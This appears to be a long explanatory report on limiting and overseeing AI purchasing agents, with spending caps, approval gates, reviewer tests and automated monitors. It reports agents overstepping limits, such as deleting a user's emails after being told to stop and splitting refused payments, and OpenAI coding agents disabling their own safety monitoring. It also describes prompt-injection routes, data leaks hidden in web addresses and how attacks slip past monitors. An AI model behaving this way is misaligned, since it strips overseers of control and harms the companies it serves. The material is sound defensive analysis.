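- They must automatically block orders outside set limits on price, value and volume, and cap the number of messages they send to a market.
- After a set number of repeated executions, the software must switch the trading system off until a designated employee turns it back on.
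- They must be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately, and to tell which algorithm and which trader or client was responsible for each one.
- Their monitoring systems must generate real-time alerts within five seconds of the relevant event.

The five-second limit applies to the alert. Staff must then act as soon as possible, but they have no fixed deadline. Alerts about possible market manipulation can wait until the next trading day, probably because spotting manipulation requires studying a pattern of orders.

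Both sets of rules still apply. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), a September study of AI trading systems, describes the US order limits and the EU's limits and kill function as mandatory. In February, ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, issued a non-binding briefing on supervising firms under the EU regulation. The Dutch regulator AFM has also published the briefing.

The briefing distinguishes soft blocks, which warn a trader but let the order proceed, from hard blocks, which stop it. Only hard blocks are compulsory, and traders must not be able to get round them by changing the limit themselves or by splitting a large order into small ones. ESMA also considers trading algorithmic even when a person has to authorise each order, because the algorithm still chose the price, timing or quantity. A company that requires human approval for its agents' purchases would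 likewise be wise to keep its hard limits.

Firms still apply the EU rules unevenly. After a flash crash in Nordic markets in 2022, ESMA and national regulators reviewed firms' controls and found that most firms had them, but that practices often differed and were "not always robust".

### The most the purchasing agents could lose in an hour

Suppose that 300 of the invented company's 1,000 daily consequential actions are payments averaging 250 dollars. Its agents then spend 75,000 dollars over a ten-hour day, and perhaps 15,000 dollars in a busy hour. Another 400 actions are messages to outsiders, and 300 change records. The company routes every tool call through a gateway, a piece of software that holds the credentials so that the agents cannot act without it. The gateway enforces five kinds of limit:

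- **Spending caps.** No payment may exceed 600 dollars, and all the agents together may spend at most 20,000 dollars in any 60 minutes.
- **Rate caps.** In any 60 minutes, the agents may make at most 60 payments, send 80 messages and change 60 records.
- **Permitted recipients.** The agents can write only to addresses on a list that finance staff maintain, and can pay immediately only to bank accounts on that list.
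- **Holding period.** A payment to any other account waits 24 hours, during which finance staff can cancel it.
- **Reversible actions.** The agents buy from sellers that accept returns. When an agent deletes a record, the software hides it for 30 days before erasing it.

If the gateway allows at most *n* payments an hour, at most *p* dollars per payment, and at most *S* dollars in total, the most the agents can spend in an hour is the smaller of *n* × *p* and *S*. The table assumes that, without a rate cap, the agents could make one payment a second.

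| Limits in force | Most the agents could spend in an hour |
|---|---|
| 600 dollars per payment | 3,600 × $600 = $2,160,000 |
| The same, with at most 60 payments an hour | 60 × $600 = $36,000 |
| The same, with a total cap | $20,000 |
| The same, with the recipient list and holding period | $20,000 to listed sellers, and nothing yet to anyone else |

The most obvious limit, the one on each payment, does little without the others. The recipient list and the holding period prevent an immediate payment to a false supplier, but they do not lower the total, and a held payment will still go out the next day if nobody looks at the queue.

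If the company returned every unwanted item for a 15% fee, the loss would fall to 3,000 dollars. It should still plan for a loss of 20,000 dollars, because it might not notice the mistake before the return period ends.

An hourly cap also allows large losses if a fault lasts all night. The agents could spend 280,000 dollars between six in the evening and eight in the morning without exceeding it. Since the company buys little at night, it could lower the cap to 1,000 dollars an hour outside working hours, which would limit overnight spending to 14,000 dollars.

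With a single shared cap, one faulty agent could also use up the whole amount and leave the other sites unable to buy anything, and an attacker might cause this deliberately. The company could add a cap of 2,000 dollars an hour for each site, much as the US rule requires limits both for each customer and for the broker as a whole. A fault at one site would then cost at most a tenth as much, and the other sites could keep buying.

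Tight limits also block legitimate purchases. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), a simulation study, tests controls on AI trading agents by measuring both how many problem orders the controls prevent and how much they hinder the agent's proper task. A company can run a similar test by applying its proposed limits to the last three months of purchases and counting the refusals. If the 20,000-dollar cap would have stopped the winter clothing order placed every October, finance staff can arrange a temporary increase before the next one. The EU regulation similarly allows exceptions for a specific trade, with approval from someone other than the trader.

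### How a payment can slip past a cap

The company's cap applies to any 60-minute period because the agents could spend 20,000 dollars at 10:59 and another 20,000 at 11:00 if the total reset at the start of each clock hour.

Requests that arrive together can cause a similar problem. Suppose the agents have spent 19,500 dollars and 50 of them each ask to pay 500 dollars at once. If the gateway checks all 50 requests before it records any of them, all 50 will pass, and the total will reach 44,500 dollars. The gateway should reserve the money as it approves each payment, so that it checks the next request against the new total. The EU regulation similarly requires firms to count every order towards their limits as soon as they send it, and the SEC criticised Knight because some of its position limits ignored outstanding orders.

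The gateway also needs to check the agents' purchases against what people asked for. If the manager requested 40 boxes of gloves and the agent has already bought 40, the gateway should refuse a forty-first, however cheap it is. Knight had no such check between incoming and outgoing orders.

A limit is only as reliable as the information it uses. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* warns that the inputs to a trading agent's controls can carry injected text. If a payment gateway relies on the agent to say whether a seller is approved, the agent might repeat a false claim from the seller's own web page. The gateway should instead check the destination bank account against the company's records. Checking the name alone is not enough, because a fraudster can send new bank details in a real supplier's name.

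Some developers use a language model to turn a written policy into limits that software can enforce. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of AI trading agents, objects that this adds unpredictability to a layer that should be predictable. A reasonable compromise is to let the model draft a rule once, have a person check and test it, and then enforce the approved version with ordinary code.

*Type-Checked Compliance* goes further and proposes writing trading limits in Lean 4, a language for mathematical proofs, so that an order goes out only with a proof that it complies. The paper goes too far when it claims that this would give regulators proof that erroneous orders cannot reach the market. A proof can show that a payment is below 600 dollars and goes to a listed account, but not that 600 was the right limit or that anyone needed the gloves.

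### What price and size do not capture

Share orders suit automatic limits unusually well. Each has a price and a size, the market supplies a recent price for comparison, and the order must pass through a firm with market access. The purchasing agent's payments are fairly similar, but a leaked document has no price or normal size to check against a limit.

Suppose injected text makes the agent e-mail the company's order history to a glove seller on the list. This is one message to a permitted address, so it breaks none of the limits. If the order history shows what the company pays the seller's rivals, the company could lose far more than 20,000 dollars in its next price negotiations. The company can return unwanted gloves, and Knight could sell its unwanted shares at a loss, but the company cannot take back the prices once the seller has seen them.

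An agent can also leak information without sending a message. When it opens a web page, it can include data in the address it requests, and whoever runs the website can read that data. The gateway would probably count this request as one of the day's 49,000 harmless lookups.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent security, recommends explicit risk budgets for trading agents. For office agents, it warns that a single injected instruction can trigger mass messaging, deleted data or misused credentials. Rate caps can contain mass messaging and deletion, but the gateway should count recipients and records rather than tool calls, because one call may send a message to 5,000 people or delete a whole folder.

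The company can limit leaks in cruder ways. It can keep the order history from agents that do not need it, block attachments, and let the agents open only listed websites. Each measure makes the agents less useful, and the last would stop them from finding a cheaper seller that is not on the list. An automated monitor that interprets messages could permit more, but it would make mistakes that a spending cap does not.

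### Who could play the broker's part

Brokers already enforce such limits on agents that trade shares. Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* reports that brokers began connecting AI agents to their platforms about six months before it was written, and that it is still unclear who pays when an agent goes wrong. But Rule 15c3-5 covers customers' orders whether a person or an agent chose them. In the EU, a broker that gives clients direct access to a market must run checks separate from the client's, and only the broker may change them.

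Nobody has an equivalent duty for the purchasing agent, and each possible candidate has a drawback.

A card network or card issuer comes closest for payments. It can refuse a payment and already runs automatic checks, but it does not see bank transfers, messages or record deletions. If the company uses two cards from different issuers, neither issuer can enforce the $20,000 total.

The agent provider may handle every tool call, so it could enforce almost any limit. But it would be less independent than a broker, because refusing calls makes its own product look worse. A company that builds its own agents, or installs open-source ones, may have no outside provider.

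The model provider sees too little of each agent's work to act as a broker. To do so, it would have to follow its customers' business far more closely than it does now.

A law could require agents to act only through a licensed gateway, but the gateway would charge fees and hold a record of what every customer buys and whom they write to. A theft from it could be worse than the theft of Drift's tokens. If the gateway were liable for the losses it let through, it would have good reason to refuse small or unfamiliar agents. If it also sold its own agents, it could use security as an excuse to exclude competitors, a suspicion Perplexity raises about Amazon.

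Several proposals borrow from financial markets without requiring a gateway for every action. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) suggests circuit breakers for markets in which agents deal with one another. These would first raise costs or slow down particular agents, and in the worst case would pause all non-essential activity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes compulsory delays between an agent's decision and its effect on the market, and automatic pauses when many agents start behaving alike. It also observes that no single organisation controls the whole of a system in which several organisations' agents interact. Each organisation would therefore govern its own agents and share arrangements for the rest, rather than one firm taking the broker's role.

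Regulators have so far concentrated on finance. In *Agents of change*, a June 2026 speech, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden expected agents to trade and to make purchases for consumers and merchants. She said that relying on a person to check every action was unlikely to be realistic, and that the Bank was considering market-wide circuit breakers or kill switches, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee warned again in November that agents reacting alike could amplify volatility, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). Because a market-wide circuit breaker responds to trouble across a whole market, it would not detect a single company's payment to a false supplier.

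A narrower duty would keep much of the benefit of the broker model. It could require card issuers and banks to let business customers set a separate spending cap and recipient list for each agent, and to enforce these limits before a payment goes out. Card issuers and banks already have the information they would need. Each business would still have to run its own gateway for messages and records, and keep a running total of spending across all its accounts.

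## Deciding which actions wait for a person's approval

Under the company's holding period, a payment to an unlisted account goes out after 24 hours unless someone cancels it. An approval gate instead holds the payment until someone approves it. This is safer when nobody is looking, but every request takes someone's time, and people who get too many requests tend to stop reading them. The company therefore has to decide which of its 1,000 daily consequential actions should wait for a person's approval.

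### Sorting actions by what a mistake would cost

*The Security Autonomy Matrix* (Zeltser, 2026), one practitioner's scheme, sets an agent's freedom separately for each kind of action. Zeltser's summary for SANS, a security training organisation, lists five classes: Read, Write, Send, Spend and Delete. A wrong read may expose data, and a wrong write may be hard to repair. Nobody can unsend a message, an agent can spend a budget before anyone notices, and a deletion may be permanent. In his main example, an agent that removes phishing emails may read every mailbox without approval, but a person must approve each deletion. He wrote the guide for security teams but says it also suits agents that pay invoices or screen résumés.

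The five classes are too coarse on their own, because a delivery query and a leaked order history both count as Send. The company can ask three more questions about each kind of action:

1. Can someone undo a mistake before the harm spreads?
2. How much money, or how many people and records, could one mistake affect?
3. Could text written by an outsider have determined the recipient, the amount or the contents?

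The third question has to be this specific because the purchasing agent reads sellers' pages in almost every task. If a manager requests gloves and the agent orders them from a listed seller, injected text can do little harm, since the company chose the payee and the spending cap. A payment to an account number that the agent found on a web page is much riskier.

The answers point to one of three treatments:

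- Approval suits an action that nobody can undo in time, if it could do a lot of damage or an outsider's text could have shaped it.
- Notice means that the action goes ahead and a named person hears about it immediately. It suits actions that someone can reverse, but only for a while.
- Later review means that staff check a sample of the records afterwards. It suits the remaining actions.

Fixed rules should screen actions before a person does. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks prohibited actions, lets low-risk ones through, and sends only the rest to a person. The invented company prohibits its agents from changing a supplier's bank details, so nobody has to review such a request.

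| Class | Action | Treatment | Number a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Look up prices and past orders | Later review | 49,000 |
| Write | Update a delivery date or stock count | Later review | 260 |
| Write | Accept a disputed delivery, which ends the company's claim | Approval | 10 |
| Delete | Remove a duplicate record, which stays recoverable for 30 days | Notice | 30 |
| Send | Send a standard message to a listed seller | Later review | 380 |
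| Send | Send an attachment or figures from the company's files | Approval | 20 |
| Spend | Buy returnable goods from a listed seller | Notice | 280 |
| Spend | Pay an unlisted account, or buy goods that the seller won't take back | Approval | 20 |

This leaves 50 approvals a day, which take a little over four hours at five minutes each. Reading all 1,000 consequential actions for a minute each would take about 17 hours.

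The company can further cut the number of actions that need approval by making more of them reversible. Zeltser suggests that the phishing agent move messages to a recoverable quarantine, so that the agent can handle routine removals alone. The purchasing company could choose sellers that let it cancel orders until dispatch.

For each workflow, Zeltser also records who is accountable for the agent's actions, where a person can step in, what harm remains possible and what would prompt a review of the decision. Every grant of autonomy has an expiry date. A significant change of model is also a reason to reconsider the grant, because it was based on how the agent performed with the old model. For payments to unlisted accounts, the company's entry might list the finance manager as the accountable person, the payment queue as the place to step in, a convincing forged invoice as the remaining risk,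 and any mistaken payment as a reason for review.

The software must enforce the approval requirement. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued after she told it to stop. The purchasing company's gateway can prevent this because it holds the credentials. If nobody answers an approval request, the gateway should refuse the action.

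*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. An agent that is refused a 500-dollar payment might try two payments of 250 dollars, so the gateway should refuse all payments to that payee for the rest of the task.

### What the reviewer needs to see

A request can look harmless because the damage happened several steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note make the agent copy the full invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer can spot the problem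 only if they know what is in the file and what the user prohibited.

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
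| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show what the action would bring about | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. It is uncertain whether arranging the information better also helped, because the study was too small to rule out that it had no effect, and Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance. Even with the best screen, reviewers approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, reviewers using either of the two fullest screens approved 7 out of 30 harmful requests.

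The volunteers also had more reason to be suspicious than a real reviewer, since half of what they saw was harmful. A reviewer who sees one bad request in 200 may well do worse.

For a payment to an unlisted account, the company's screen should show the manager's original request, the exact amount and account, and where the agent got the account number. *Let the Agent Do It?* also recommends showing whether the action is recoverable. As with spending limits, the gateway should take these facts from its own records, not from the agent. The approval should cover only the details on the screen, so that any change to the amount or account requires a new approval.

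Many current approval prompts show much less. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31, the prompt showed the user too little. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code is in that file. In 80, including some of the same reports, users had let the agent act without asking.

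### What people do when the requests keep coming

The largest set of figures on approval comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users accept 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of plans, the outlines that the agent presents before it starts work.

Many users also avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or told the product to stop asking about commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the underlying problem "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve.

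These data come from Anthropic, which published the 97% figure to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated monitor. Outsiders cannot check the figures, though the reports about users' files describe similar behaviour.

In an earlier study of agent autonomy, also based on its own data, Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users were more likely to let the agent run without any manual approval. Among people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions did this in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

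Experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of its stretches of work, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times. Anthropic concludes that the experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary.

That is plausible, but people also interrupt agents for reasons other than oversight. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Anthropic's own model classified, 32% supplied missing technical information or a correction, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks that need more help. Watching and interrupting works reasonably well for programming, where people can often restore the previous version. It would not help the purchasing company if the agent had already paid a false supplier.

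Claude Code sometimes stops on its own to ask for clarification, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. This is useful when a request is ambiguous, but the company cannot rely on it for security, because an agent following injected text may see nothing to clarify.

In Yan's experiment, people who did not work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond the tasks participants had given the agent, though no attacker was involved. The 34 participants who had to approve every action accepted 40.3% of the extra ones.

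Their answers varied a lot by action. Most (88%) let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, but 35% let it permanently delete an old timesheet, 32% let it buy a 25-dollar lounge pass and 21% let it announce publicly that they were travelling. Counting the phone call as a mistake is debatable, since many people would be glad of it. Excluding the call lowers the acceptance rate to 32%. Participants averaged about 11 minutes on the study, so fatigue probably explains little of this acceptance. They may have found the extra actions reasonable.

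Another 35 people first wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. When the agent asked, they accepted two thirds of the extra actions. Their overall blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who reviewed each action individually. Yan recruited some of this group separately, which weakens the comparison, but the result is still a reason to be wary of relying on "ask" rules. They only postpone the decision, so the company should settle as many cases as it can in advance.

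### How to test whether reviewers are paying attention

Anthropic acknowledges that most of Claude Code's approval prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful person would also accept. The 97% acceptance rate therefore does not prove that users were careless.

Suppose the purchasing company's gate receives 1,000 requests, 5 of them harmful. One reviewer refuses all 5 harmful requests and 25 harmless ones. Another refuses 30 harmless requests and approves all 5 harmful ones. Both have an acceptance rate of 97%, so the company can't tell from that rate which reviewer stopped the harmful actions.

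A company can test whether a reviewer catches harmful requests by planting some that look harmful but have no effect if approved. The company knows the reviewer should refuse these requests, so it can count how many the reviewer wrongly approves.

Anthropic ran a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated monitor blocked 89% of the same commands.

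This is much better evidence of inattention than the acceptance rate, although the testers probably had less reason to be careful than people at work. They used an environment set up for the study, so a bad command could not have damaged their own projects. They knew Anthropic was evaluating them, but not what it was measuring.

The purchasing company could plant 20 errors a month among its 1,000 requests. Some should be easy to spot, such as an order for 400 boxes of gloves when the manager asked for 40. Others should resemble likely attacks, such as a real supplier's name with a new account number, or an attachment containing the order history. The gateway would block every planted request even if the reviewer approved it. The company should tell staff that it runs these tests, but not when they will happen.

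If the reviewers refuse 17 of the 20 planted errors, their detection rate is 85%. With so few tests, the true rate could plausibly be between about 62% and 97%, so the company should combine several months' results before drawing conclusions. It should also check how many harmless requests the reviewers refuse, since someone who refuses everything would catch every planted error.

Planting errors may also make reviewers more careful. In this example, it raises the share of bad requests from 0.5% to about 2.5%, which gives reviewers more reason to expect one. The measured detection rate would then apply only as long as the tests continue.

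### When the result looks right but the work was wrong

A reviewer may approve an action that looks sensible without knowing that the agent reached it by a bad shortcut. Passi and Singh saw this during their fieldwork, citing notes from October to December 2025. They studied a laboratory whose biologists and computer scientists give coding agents ordinary research tasks, then examine the results and records to see how the agents did them.

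Passi and Singh describe a "goal-plan-execution gap" between what a user asks for and what the agent does. An agent may misunderstand the goal, or form a good plan and then not follow it.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly before averaging the group, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer was within the accepted range, and the researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's procedure. Passi and Singh conclude that post-hoc auditing, or reviewing an agent's work after it has finished, has to cover the method as well as the result.

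Such reviews can be slow. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about US presidents' birthplaces. They also warn against relying on the agent's own explanation as a shortcut.

Monitoring an agent in real time is harder still, because the reviewer has to understand the information before it is too late to act. Passi and Singh recommend showing a few informative signs instead of a full stream of activity. One researcher used a simple graph of a fly's left and right front legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. But some mistakes may not show in the graph. For example, if the agent moves data between two programming languages that number video frames differently, every label can be off by one frame while the graph still looks plausible.

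The third practice, steering, means giving the agent instructions and limits before it starts. The laboratory's researchers disagreed about how much of the method the instructions should include. The agent had to guess when instructions were short, but long ones risked leaving it little to work out. In a small trial, the agent did slightly worse with short instructions but cost more to run with long ones.

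The fieldwork covers a single laboratory whose staff investigate agents' mistakes as part of their job, so it cannot show how common such mistakes are elsewhere. But similar mistakes could easily occur in purchasing. Suppose an agent claims to have compared five sellers but checked only one. If the price is reasonable, the manager will probably approve the purchase. The request should therefore include the five quotes, and reviewers should later repeat a few of the comparisons, even for purchases that looked fine.

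### Whether approval mainly shifts the blame

Passi and Singh argue that agent makers often treat the user as the safety mechanism. They quote OpenAI's announcement of ChatGPT's agent mode, which told users "you're always in control". They fear that such users will take the blame when something goes wrong, becoming what the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls "moral crumple zones".

The experiments largely support the claim that people make poor safety mechanisms. Reviewers missed most of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test and approved a substantial share of the bad requests in the other two. There is less evidence that reviewers are then blamed. None of the laboratory cases that Passi and Singh describe involves someone being punished for approving an agent's mistake.

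Anthropic also opposes laws that would require a person to approve every action, arguing that this would cause friction without necessarily improving safety. The company has a commercial interest in that position, since its product is more useful with fewer interruptions, but the figures on routine prompts support the argument.

There is still a case for requiring a person's approval for rare actions that nobody can undo. Zeltser reserves approval for actions where a mistake couldn't be reversed before the damage spreads, and Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The evidence for this narrower use is encouraging but indirect. Users reject plans far more often than individual commands, but they may simply prefer another approach rather than have spotted a danger. Reviewers in Anthropic's test did better early in the session but still missed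 most of the planted commands. None of Anthropic, Hossain and colleagues, or Yan tested experienced staff who review a few high-stakes requests a day with enough time for each.

If 5 harmful requests reach the purchasing company's gate in a month, reviewers who perform as badly as Anthropic's testers will stop fewer than one on average, while reviewers who do as well as the volunteers with the best screen will stop nearly four. Either is better than no gate, and the 50 daily approvals take only about four hours of staff time. But the company also needs its spending caps and recipient list, because some harmful requests will get through.

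The company can also divide blame more fairly. For each approval, it should save what the screen showed, how long the reviewer took and how many requests that person handled that day. If the screen did not show that an account number came from a stranger's web page, whoever designed the screen is mainly at fault. Passi and Singh similarly want organisations to give reviewers the time, training and authority to do the job.

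The EU's AI Act, which will require human oversight of high-risk agents, does not prescribe a test of whether the overseers notice mistakes.

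## Building and testing an automated monitor

The approval gate holds 50 actions a day. The other 950 consequential actions and 49,000 lookups go ahead without a person reading them first. An automated monitor can check these in seconds and does not get tired. But it makes mistakes, so the company has to choose what the monitor checks and then measure how often it is wrong.

### Before, during or after the action

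A monitor that checks an action before it takes effect can prevent the harm, but the agent has to wait for each check. Suppose each check takes two seconds and costs one cent. Checking all 50,000 calls would cost $500 a day and add nearly 28 hours of waiting, spread across all the agents. Checking only the 1,000 consequential calls would cost $10 and add 33 minutes.

A monitor can instead read a run at intervals while the agent keeps working. It then sees several steps together, which helps when each looks harmless by itself. OpenAI checks its staff's programming agents at the end of each turn, and whenever an agent condenses its earlier work to free up space, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The company is moving towards checks no more than 30 minutes apart. That interval may suit programming, but the purchasing agents could spend their whole hourly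 cap of 20,000 dollars in 30 minutes.

Checking afterwards delays nothing, and it can take few resources if the company reads only a sample. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), Anthropic reviews its employees' use of Claude afterwards and reads only 0.2% of some traffic, so a single bad run in that traffic has a 1 in 500 chance of being read. The incidents in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests were in the sampled traffic.

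The purchasing company's gateway already holds every call while it applies the hard limits, so the company can easily check consequential actions there before they run. It can check most lookups afterward.

### What the monitor reads

Auto mode, the monitor that replaced most approval prompts in Claude Code, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue the monitor into a bad decision, and removes tool outputs because injected text usually arrives in them. If a web page tells an agent to send passwords to a stranger's site and the agent tries to do so, the monitor checks that call without having read the page.

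A drawback of this design is that the monitor cannot tell where a detail came from. In the purchasing example, it would see the account number in a payment but not the web page that supplied it. The gateway could add the source from its own records.

Anthropic also tried two other sets of inputs for the monitor. When the monitor read the agent's messages and the tool results as well, it did worse on cases where the agent had overstepped. When it read only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these cases but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

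Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI's internal monitors also read this text, which can reveal a bad plan before the agent carries it out. But Passi and Singh warn that such reasoning is often inaccurate or incomplete in ways that are hard to detect. In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, then its newest model, was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. A monitor can reasonably raise an alert based on the reasoning, but it should not treat innocent-looking reasoning as grounds to clear a suspicious payment.

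Network records show which addresses a computer contacted and how much data it sent. They do not depend on the agent's account of its work and can show activity that never appeared as a tool call. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has added checks for intrusions, data leaving its systems and unusual volumes of traffic, even on connections it has approved. These records would do little to expose the purchasing agent that e-mails the order history to a listed seller, because the connection would look like ordinary e-mail. They also would not show a thief using stolen credentials from another computer.

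The more text the monitor reads, the greater the privacy risk. Messages and reasoning can include customers' names, confidential prices or a manager's remark about a colleague, and an outside firm running the monitor would receive all of it. The company could send the monitor only the manager's request, the tool call and a few facts from the gateway, and open the full record only after an alert. Network records usually reveal less about what people wrote, though they still show whom an agent contacted.

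### What it may block, and who reads its alerts

A monitor can refuse an action, hold it for a person, or let it through and raise an alert. Auto mode refuses actions, and its default settings have more than 20 rules, covering actions such as deleting data irreversibly, disabling logs and sending internal files outside the organisation. The agent is told why the action was refused and instructed to find a safer way to do the task. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the software stops and asks the user, or ends the run if no user is present.

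A false alarm therefore usually means one retry, which is fine for programming. Retrying works less well for payments, because an agent looking for another way to pay may find a worse one. The purchasing company could set the monitor to block attachments that contain the order history, and to hold unusual payments for finance staff to review.

The monitor should be able to refuse actions that the hard limits allow, but never to override those limits. The agent must also be unable to change the monitor's settings, because OpenAI's coding agents have disabled safety monitoring during routine tasks (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*).

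Alerts should go to someone who can recognise the problem and has the authority to stop the agent. The site manager knows whether she asked for 400 boxes of gloves, so she is a good person to ask about an odd order, but she would not know that agents at three other sites had just paid the same new supplier. Alerts about payments should go to finance staff, and alerts about leaks and stolen credentials to whoever handles the company's security.

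### Four true alerts among 254

Even if a monitor has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, whether people can use its alerts depends on which calls it checks.

| | All 50,000 calls | The 1,000 consequential calls |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 5 | 5 |
| True alerts | 5 × 0.8 = 4 | 5 × 0.8 = 4 |
| False alarms | 49,995 × 0.005 ≈ 250 | 995 × 0.005 ≈ 5 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 1.6% | 44% |
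| Time to review them at five minutes each | 21 hours | 45 minutes |

If a monitor with detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f* checks *N* actions, of which *h* are harmful, the share of its alerts that are true is *dh* / (*dh* + *f*(*N* − *h*)). When harmful actions are rare, *N* − *h* is so much larger than *h* that even a small *f* can make most alerts false.

The 49,000 lookups account for about 245 of the false alarms and none of the true alerts. To produce only five false alarms over all 50,000 calls, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

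In an account of its automated code reviewer, OpenAI says it accepted somewhat lower detection to reduce false alarms, because users bypass a slow or noisy system.

The arithmetic supports placing the blocking monitor only on consequential calls, provided that those calls cause all the harm. But a call that leaks data through a web address, for example, would count as a lookup, so the monitor would miss it. Lookups can also give early warning. If an agent reads every site's invoices or searches for passwords, it has not yet changed anything, but something has probably gone wrong. If the company adds a tool that sends messages and forgets to list it as consequential, the monitor will not check that tool's calls either.

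A second monitor could check each run of lookups as a whole after it finishes. If the 50,000 calls make up 1,000 runs and the monitor wrongly flags 0.5% of those runs, it raises five false alarms a day. The false alarm rate would probably be higher, because a long run has more steps that the monitor could misclassify, but even 2% would mean only 20 a day. Nobody would have to answer these alerts within minutes, since this monitor doesn't block anything.

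### Auto mode and auto-review

Anthropic and OpenAI have each measured and published error rates for monitors in their own programming agents. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes auto-review, the monitor in OpenAI's agent, Codex.

| Monitor and type of error | Rate | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode: harmless actions blocked | 0.4% | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff |
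| Auto mode: oversteps missed | 17% | 52 real cases |
| Auto mode: data leaks missed | 5.7% | 1,000 generated attempts |
| Auto-review: requests refused that users had approved | 0.9% | Real requests by OpenAI's staff in March 2026 |
| Auto-review: oversteps missed | 9.7% | Synthetic cases |
| Auto-review: actions prompted by injected text missed | 0.7% | Synthetic cases |

Auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those in the current project without a check, because users can usually restore an earlier version. A quick first stage checks everything else. It answers only yes or no, errs towards blocking, and wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless calls. A slower second stage reasons about the flagged calls and clears most of them. If the purchasing company's monitor performed the same way, about 85 of its 995 harmless consequential calls would go to the second stage, and about 4 would still be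 flagged after it.

The second stage also clears some harmful actions. On the real oversteps, the miss rate rises from 6.6% after the first stage to 17% after both. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is more informative than the results on generated attacks. But with only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or the company flagged it later, so the sample leaves out oversteps that nobody noticed.

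In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the monitor recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the monitor treated this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. A purchasing monitor could make the same mistake if a manager wrote "sort out the glove supplier" and the agent tried to change the supplier's bank details.

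A harsher test, summarised in BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, found far more misses. Its 128 scenarios varied how much an action could affect and how risky the setting was. Auto mode let through 81% of the 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority and blocked 19.8% of the permitted ones. Some unauthorised actions got through because they never reached the monitor, but it still missed 70.3% of those of the type it is supposed to check. The 81% figure is a poor estimate for ordinary use because BestHub is a secondary source and the scenarios were artificial. The experiment does show how much the result depends on the test cases.

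Anthropic has since strengthened auto mode with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted synthetic attacks into records of real programming sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic. Anthropic gave the monitor more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo then tested it again, including on attacks Anthropic had not seen. Anthropic reports that the miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%.

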